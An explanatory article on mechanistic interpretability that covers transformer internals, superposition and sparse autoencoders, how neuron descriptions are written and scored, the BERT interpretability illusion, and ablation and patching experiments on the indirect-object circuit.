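# Assigning functions to neural network components that are active across tasks

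## Components, tasks and what counts as a function

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. Much of the work consists of functional attributions, which are claims about what a given part of the network does on a stated range of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and test it. Proposing a role is hard when the same part is active on many kinds of text, as is usual in language models.

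### How a transformer produces the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software running the model uses these to pick the next token. To produce a paragraph, the software appends each new token to the input and runs the model again.

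Inside the model, each token position starts out as a vector, a list of *d* numbers. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. The residual stream after any layer is therefore the initial vector plus the outputs of all the earlier parts.

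The attention term is itself a sum over attention heads, the units that move information from earlier positions to the current one. At position *t* a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at each position *s* up to *t*, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_s A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

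A head "attends to" a word when the attention weight *A* on that word's position is large. The value vectors *v* and the matrix *W_O* determine what the head then adds to the residual stream. Where a head attends and what it writes therefore depend on different parameters, so neither can be inferred from the other.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. The neuron's row of $W_1$ determines which patterns in the residual stream activate it, and its column of $W_2$ determines the direction it adds when active.

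To get the logits, the model multiplies the residual stream after the last layer by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP block (layer normalisation aside). Sharkey and colleagues call such a term a direct effect. It excludes the component's indirect effects, which come from later components reading its output.

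"Component" can mean a part of any size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models that are all small by current standards. Each has between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### Circuits, features and shared neurons

A behaviour usually depends on several components acting together. Researchers call the responsible subgraph a circuit. Its nodes are components, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A much-studied case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a book to", the model should continue with Mary, which occurs once, rather than John, which occurs twice. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the circuit for this behaviour includes heads that copy candidate names to the final position and heads that lower the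 logit of the repeated name.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes their functions harder to assign. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that acts as one unit of meaning. For example, a layer with two neurons can encode three features, with city names along (1, 0), code tokens along (0, 1) and dates along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron's activation is 1 for a city and 0.6 for a date, so a value of 0.6 could mean either a date or a weak city signal. A later component can still separate the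 features by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and ignoring scores below a threshold such as 0.9. A date on its own scores 1 on the date direction and only 0.6 on the city direction. This method fails when a city and a code token are present together, because the activations are then (1, 1), which scores 1.4 on the date direction, and the later component wrongly detects a date.

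Packing features this way helps only if they rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this trade-off in small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

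It is less certain that large models do the same. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition because they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, a mathematical result that Barez and colleagues attribute to Lecomte and colleagues.

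If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes coefficients *z*, its decoder multiplies them by the dictionary *D*, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

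The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary has several times more entries than *h* has dimensions. These entries are the SAE's latents, and in current work "feature" often means one of them. Many latents are easier to interpret than neurons. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that other decompositions of the same activations exist, so the latents are not a unique inventory of the network's parts. "Feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues worked with "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", and conceded that this was slightly circular.

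### Responding, representing and contributing

Asking what a component does can mean several things. *The component responds to X* is a claim about which inputs activate it. *The component represents X* is a claim about the information its activation carries. *The component contributes Y to a behaviour* is a claim about how the output would change if the component's activation were different. Interpretability papers often move from one of these claims to another, although each requires different evidence.

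In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) separately measure what a head responds to, its direct effect on the output, and its contribution to the model's behaviour. They studied indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from throughout training. In the fully trained model with 160 million parameters, the head responds to the repeated name, placing on average 0.934 of its attention from the final position on that name's second mention. Projecting the head's output vector onto the name's row of the unembedding matrix gives −6.22, so its direct effect is to lower the name's logit. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output with its average over other prompts and positions (a form of ablation), the correct name's lead over the repeated name shrank by 2.66 logits. The head therefore contributes to the behaviour, though not alone,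 since the model still ranked the correct name above the repeated one on 78 percent of prompts.

They chose the corresponding head in two larger models by the same procedure, and the three quantities do not rise and fall together.

| Pythia model | Attention to second mention | Direct output projection on repeated name | Loss of correct name's lead when the head is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
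| 410M | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| 1B | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

The 1B head has the largest direct projection and the smallest effect when replaced. Comparisons across models are rough, because the scale of the logits may differ. The two measures can also diverge within one model, because the direct projection ignores what later components do with the head's output. Those components can partly compensate for a missing head, which Hu and colleagues discuss as self-repair.

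These numbers don't establish that the head *represents* repetition. The second "John" in the example is a repeated name, but it is also the subject of its clause, and earlier layers may already have made it a likely word. The head could be attending to it for any of these reasons, and separating them requires varying one while holding the others fixed. Dahiya and Blondin did something like this with a different group of heads, which push the model towards the repeated name early in training. They replaced only the value vectors that those heads took from the name's first mention, using the ones for the other name instead, and the heads' contribution moved to the other name. This is good evidence that those heads carry the identity of a name, which a drop in performance after ablation could not have shown.

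Researchers disagree about what it takes for an internal state to "represent" something. The weakest definition in *Use and usability* (2026) counts any internal state that carries information about something as representing it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. Under this definition, a person's heart rate represents their anxiety. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also requires that the system use the information and that the state be able to misrepresent. For example, a detector of repeated names would misrepresent if it fired on a name that had occurred only once.

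The weak reading matters in practice because much of the evidence supports only that reading. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, shows only that the property is recoverable. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not need, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to the output. How strongly a component responds is an equally poor guide. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which some heads with high attention weights could be removed with almost no loss of performance, while heads for rare words, with lower average weights, proved essential.

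A component's contribution may change sign from one set of inputs to another. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed a head in GPT-2 Small that attends back to a word when earlier layers are already predicting it, and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict another "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Across ordinary web text this reduces the model's error. In the name task, however, the word that earlier layers are predicting is usually the correct name, so the head lowers the logit of the right answer. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had described such heads as systematically favouring the wrong answer. They had measured the contribution correctly for their inputs, but their description would mislead a reader who took it for the head's general function.

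### Where a task begins and ends

A functional attribution therefore has to specify the inputs on which it holds, but the network's weights don't determine which inputs to choose. A language model is trained on a mixed collection of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Recipes, court judgments and code all change the same weights, and a single sentence may require recalling a date, matching a verb to its subject and closing a quotation mark. Ordinary next-token training doesn't label these tasks, and the finished weights contain no list of them or record of which components serve each one.

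Researchers decide what counts as a task. Barez and colleagues explain that in research on the circuit behind a capability, the capability is "defined as a dataset of queries that exercise it". Researchers also choose which answers count as correct and how to score them. The usual score for the name task compares the logits of the two names and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Early in training, this score can show a clear preference between the names on prompts where the model would mostly produce some other word. At the snapshot where Pythia 160M does worst on the task, Dahiya and Blondin found that the repeated name ranked on average about 15th among all possible next tokens and the correct name about 29th.

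The boundaries between tasks are also a matter of choice. Li and Subramani count ARC Easy and ARC Challenge as two of their six tasks, although both consist of multiple-choice science questions and differ mainly in difficulty. Another researcher could reasonably treat them as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) demonstrates that circuit-finding methods return a circuit even for a dataset that mixes two tasks, so finding a circuit does not show that a dataset contains only one task.

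There are two reasons to expect components to recur across whatever tasks a researcher defines. First, different tasks can need the same operation. Finding an earlier occurrence of the current word is useful in stories, code and lists of names, and a network that learns the operation once can apply it in all of them. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea that generalisation arises from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. Second, networks have limited capacity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises work on toy models in which the features that most reduced the training error got their own dimensions, while less important ones shared dimensions or went unrepresented.

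A component that is active in several tasks may have one function or several. An attention head that performs the same operation in ten tasks has one function, and a good description of it would cover all ten. A neuron that fires for both cities and dates because the two rarely occur together has two unrelated functions. A list of the tasks in which a component is active, or in which ablating it harms performance, does not distinguish the two cases.

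If a developer removes a component because it contributes to an unwanted behaviour, and that component also serves arithmetic or grammar, those abilities will get worse too. Tests confined to the unwanted behaviour will not show this. Li and Subramani raise this concern about model editing and safety interventions that assume each behaviour has a separable circuit, because the circuits of heads and MLP blocks they extracted for different tasks shared most of their components. Monitoring has a similar weakness. An alarm tied to a feature that was labelled "deception" on one set of prompts will give false alarms if the feature also responds to fiction, and it may miss deception in a new setting if that deception runs through other components.

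## Describing a component from the inputs that activate it

A label such as "deception" usually comes from reading examples. A researcher runs a large corpus of text through the model, records the component's activation at each token, and ranks the passages by their highest activation. The researcher then describes the component by what the top passages have in common, and tests whether that description predicts which passages activate the component, using passages that were not used to write it.

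### Automated descriptions and their scores

Reading passages by hand takes too long when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and wrote a short description. Then, given only the description and some new text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at every token, a step known as simulation. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *â*:

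$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The sums run over tokens, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the description did not help predict them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

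Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a language model is given the description and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. If a feature responds to "return" only in financial text, the description "the word return" can score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but it will score worse on detection because it omits the context.

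All these scores require one number per token or passage, but an attention head outputs a vector. To get a number, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, chose a later neuron that promotes a particular word and took the dot product of the head's output with that neuron's input weights. GPT-4 then compared prompts on which the head strongly activated the neuron with prompts on which it did not. One head was active before the second "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", but not before the "as" in "such as". When GPT-4 used its descriptions of heads in GPT-2 Large to classify new prompts, the average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. GPT-4 did badly on heads that respond when an earlier phrase recurs. Each of those prompts repeats a different phrase, so the prompts share a relation but no words or topic.

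### Precision, recall and the top of the ranking

A description of a neuron can fit sentences that don't activate the neuron, or miss sentences that do. Precision and recall measure these two errors separately. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sentences in a corpus activate a neuron above a threshold fixed in advance. The description "mentions a song" fits 100 sentences, of which 80 activate the neuron. Precision is the share of fitting sentences that activate the neuron, 80/100 = 0.8. Recall is the share of activating sentences that the description fits, 80/200 = 0.4. Most of the sentences that fit the description activate the neuron, but the description misses 120 of the 200 activating sentences.

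The broader description "is about culture" might fit 2,000 sentences, including 190 of the 200 that activate the neuron. Its recall is 190/200 = 0.95, but its precision is only 190/2,000 = 0.095, because most sentences about culture don't activate the neuron.

Now suppose that the 20 highest-ranked sentences all mention songs. They are all about culture too, so someone who reads only those 20 will find that both descriptions fit every sentence. The 120 activating sentences without songs rank lower, and the 1,810 sentences about culture that don't activate the neuron rank lower still. In a common test for vision models, people judge whether the top-ranked inputs fit a description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this test measures only recall, and only on the strongest activations.

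Inputs in the middle of the ranking can also reveal a different function. In the superposition example, dates activate the first neuron less strongly than city names do, so city names would fill the top of its ranking, and a researcher who looked only at the top would miss the dates.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about top examples predates automated description. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google transformer that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer. They call each coordinate a neuron, although these are closer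 to coordinates of the residual stream than to the hidden units of an MLP block.

The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported a past event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who used only one of these corpora could have described the neuron confidently, but the other two would have contradicted that description.

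To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Each set contained the ten sentences that ranked highest for a randomly chosen neuron, the ten that ranked highest for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

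| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. The sentences that most strongly activated a random direction looked as meaningful as those for a neuron, even though a random direction mixes all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions and there is no reason to expect the network to use it as a unit. Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence that a component is a natural unit to describe.

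Part of the explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. A neuron's top ten sentences from two corpora therefore come from different regions, and they often activate the neuron to different degrees. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs and found that the ranges of a neuron's top-ten activations overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other.

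Bolukbasi and colleagues think the sets have patterns because BERT places sentences with similar meanings near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. They measured how closely the similarities within a top-ten set matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are low on a scale that runs to 1, so local similarity may not fully explain the patterns. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, ranging from 0.56 per direction for one to 1.6 for another.

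Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might encode a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction. To look for directions, they sorted each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent did so in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, so some global directions probably exist, but most trends appeared in only some of the corpora.

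The study covered BERT's last layer and looked only informally at earlier ones. Neuron 221 could still have a single function, such as responding to proper names, which appear in all the example sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for it. To test this, one would need to check how the neuron responds to other sentences with proper names, including those far from the top of the ranking.

### Testing the scores

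Using several corpora exposes some bad descriptions, but only if the score falls when a description is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks that start with a correct description. The *missing labels test* removes a random half of the inputs it fits, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the description fits twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. Recall fails the extra labels test because it does not penalize false matches, and precision fails the missing labels test because it does not penalize omissions.

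Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 metrics, and five passed. These include the correlation used in simulation and the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the song example, F1 is 0.53 for "mentions a song" and 0.17 for "is about culture". Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a metric is good.

Correlation passed only when the test inputs were a random sample. It failed the extra labels test when the inputs mixed top-ranked excerpts with random ones, as Bills and colleagues had done to save computation. The reason is that such a mixture contains few or no false matches. In the example of 10,000 sentences, if the correct description fits exactly the 200 that activate the neuron, the test adds 200 false matches among the other 9,800. A random sample of 25 sentences contains 0.5 false matches on average, and about 60 percent of such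 samples contain none. None of the top-ranked sentences can be false matches, because they all activate the neuron.

The description also depends on which examples are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI found that using only the passages that activated a feature most strongly produced concise descriptions that missed much of what activated it. Sampling equally from each tenth of the activation range sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful. Sampling activating passages at random covered more of the variety but sometimes captured the strongest activations less well. For detection tests, the researchers combined activating passages from across the range with twenty random passages that did not activate the feature.

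Even a balanced test can contain clues to its answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. In 91.3 percent of the activating excerpts, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cropped the text around that token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979 for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, while language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but the rule still scored 0.880 when the marks in the non-activating excerpts were placed at random.

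The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. But because the shortcut was available, a high score on these tests is poor evidence for a description. Chen therefore cut new excerpts at random positions and compared each description with one taken from another feature. On these excerpts, a commercial model reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with the swapped ones, so the descriptions did contain information about their features.

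Scores for individual features can also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE features repeatedly, each time with a new random draw of activating examples. They estimated the share of score variation due to lasting differences between features, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor. For Pythia 160M, the estimate was 0.18 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. The top ten features in one draw often overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. Averages over all features were much steadier, with average detection scores staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

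Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, since a feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code may be specialised. However, van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar collections of web text. A score from one corpus is therefore weak evidence about an individual feature.

### Descriptions based on outputs

The descriptions so far cover only what activates a component. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes features by their effects on the model's predictions. One feature in the paper activates mainly on text about business and competition, and promotes words about war. These two facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

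They used two methods. *VocabProj* applies layer normalisation to the feature's direction, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, and lists the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. Like the direct projection that Dahiya and Blondin applied to a head's output, it leaves out indirect effects. *TokenChange* captures some of them by setting the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts and recording which logits change most on average. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

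To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated text while amplifying the feature, and also while amplifying each of two other features. A language model had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, descriptions from top examples passed 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for VocabProj and 55 percent for TokenChange. Descriptions from top examples usually did better at predicting which inputs activate a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

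Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 percent the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for 13 percent they had no clear relation. Even for these features, then, a label based only on inputs would have misled a reader about the output in a sizeable minority of cases.

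Output descriptions can also reveal gaps in the corpus. Neuronpedia listed some Gemma features as "dead" because no text in its corpus had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in MLP blocks. Many of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one other token, so they show that the features can activate, but not that they do so in ordinary text.

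### Sampling a component that is active in many kinds of text

A researcher can combine these findings into a procedure for describing a component that is active in stories, code and reference works. They first keep the corpora separate and divide the passages in each into bands by activation, using the same boundaries for every corpus. Otherwise "strong" could mean different things in different corpora, as it often did for BERT. They then read a random sample from every band, including passages that don't activate the component, write a description from half of the passages and test it on the rest.

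Strong activations are rare, so a sample with equal numbers of sentences from each activation band contains far too many of them, and raw counts make the description look more accurate than it is. To correct for this, each band's results have to be weighted by the band's share of the corpus. The table gives an invented example for a corpus of 100,000 sentences, with 50 test sentences from each band.

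| Activation | Sentences in the corpus | Test sentences that fit the description | Estimated fits in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 50 of 50 | 100 |
| Medium | 900 | 25 of 50 | 450 |
| Weak | 4,000 | 5 of 50 | 400 |
| None | 95,000 | 1 of 50 | 1,900 |

In the raw sample, 80 of the 81 sentences that fit the description activate the component, a precision of 0.99. The description fits 80 of the 150 activating sentences, a recall of 0.53. After scaling, precision is 950/2,850 = 0.33 and recall is 950/5,000 = 0.19. The precision estimate depends heavily on a single sentence in the bottom row, which represents 1,900 sentences. One more fitting sentence there would reduce precision to 0.2. A better method is to search the corpus directly for sentences that fit the description and count how many activate the component.

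The search also finds inputs that fit the description but don't activate the component. These show where the description is too broad, so the researcher can revise it and test it again on new sentences. If the description holds for stories but not for code, the report should give a separate description for each. The researcher can repeat the whole test with a new sample to see whether the score is stable, and with another component's description to see how much of the score comes from the test itself.

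Better sampling can't separate properties that always occur together. For example, if every repeated name is also the subject of its clause, sampling can't determine which property activates the component. Different descriptions for stories and code also don't prove that the component has two functions, because one operation can have different triggers in different texts.

Activation also doesn't show whether the model uses the component the way the description suggests. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested this on the descriptions from Bills and colleagues. If a neuron carries information about years, replacing its activation with the value from a sentence about a different year should change the model's output accordingly. Such replacements had little or none of the predicted effect, even for the descriptions with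 the highest GPT-4 scores.

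## Measuring what a component causes within one task

To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers change the component's activation and measure how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement activation, the inputs and how they score the output. Much of this work studies indirect object identification (IOI), because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave a detailed account of how GPT-2 Small performs it. Later researchers have built on that account and used it to check new methods.

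### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. They attributed most of this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

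1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and carry the signal to the final position.
3. *Name-mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. The signal alters their queries so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

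Previous-token heads and induction heads supply the same signal by a second route. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the next. An induction head completes repeated sequences by attending to B after "A B … A" and making B more likely. The circuit also includes two heads that lower the correct name's logit and eight backup heads that matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

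### Ablation

The simplest causal test is to remove a component's contribution. *Zero ablation* sets its output to zero, *mean ablation* replaces its output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces its output with its output on another input.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later components may depend on a constant that the ablated component normally supplies. Suppose, hypothetically, that a head writes 10 units along some direction when no name repeats and 12 when one does. On a prompt with a repeated name, zero ablation removes all 12 units, and performance may collapse because later layers need the constant 10, which is unrelated to names. Mean ablation that replaces the head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name removes only the 2 units that signal the repetition.

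The choice of sentences to average over also matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences from the same templates with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

A fall in performance shows that, on these inputs, the model depends on the difference between the original activation and its replacement. It doesn't show what information the activation carried, or that the component is specialised for the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks one at a time, the model still did the task well unless the ablated block was the first. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that the connection from the input embeddings to this block is often crucial in other tasks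 too, so removing the block probably damages the model's general processing of text. The ablation result is therefore not enough to show that the first block identifies indirect objects.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. The model shows the behaviour on the clean input, but on the corrupted input it does not, or it gives a different answer. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and saves the activations, then reruns it on one input with a chosen activation copied from the other. Because the inputs are otherwise the same, the change in output reflects only that difference.

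Copying can go in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two small circuits to show that these tests can give different answers.

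In the first circuit, component C produces the answer only if both A and B signal it. Noising either A or B removes the answer, so noising reveals that both matter. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the second circuit, a signal from either A or B is enough. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies the signal. Denoising C restores the answer in both circuits, since C's clean activation contains the results of everything before it.

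A patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched component encodes relevant information, because that component may supply only one of two signals that the model needs together. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that doesn't follow in such cases.

The corrupted input also determines which property the experiment can detect. For the clean sentence "Mary and John … John", whose answer is Mary, different corruptions isolate different properties:

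| Corrupted names | Answer | What differs from the clean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The identity of the names, but not their positions |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | The positions of the names, but not the answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| Anna and Bob … Charlie | None | The names and whether one is repeated |

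Wang and colleagues used such pairs to find out what the S-inhibition heads write. The heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where it first occurred. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both of these signals was different, and measured the correct name's average lead in logits:

| Signal about position | Original name signal | Unrelated name signal | Reversed name signal |
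|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the name signal alone halved the correct name's lead. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and position matters more.

### How the score affects the result

The usual score for IOI is the logit difference between the two names, which is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that predict that some name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust this score most, partly because a component that adds one logit in favour of "Mary" changes it by one whatever the other components do. By contrast, they note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

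Accuracy can miss a large effect because it changes only when another token overtakes the correct one. It can also attribute the whole effect to one component that happens to push the answer over the threshold, even when many components contributed equally.

The logit difference can make a patch seem to restore behaviour when it has only disrupted the model. Suppose the correct name's logit is 4 higher than the wrong name's on the clean input and 4 lower on the corrupted input. A patch that disrupts the model until the two logits are equal moves the difference from −4 to 0, so it seems to have restored half of the behaviour, although it has supplied no information about the right answer. Checking each logit separately can expose this, because the wrong name's logit will have fallen while the correct name's will have hardly risen.

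### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect everything after it, so it cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that only influences another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be another head's queries, keys or values, or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the original and the new input, and save all activations.
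2. Start another run on the original input. Hold every attention head at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the new input.
3. Let the MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute.
4. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
5. Run the original input once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every path that goes through them. The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and found three heads in the last layers, the name movers, that raised the correct name's lead. They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads' values led the researchers back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

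A path shows that one component influences another, but identifying a component's function requires separate evidence. The name movers placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a name mover writes, and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

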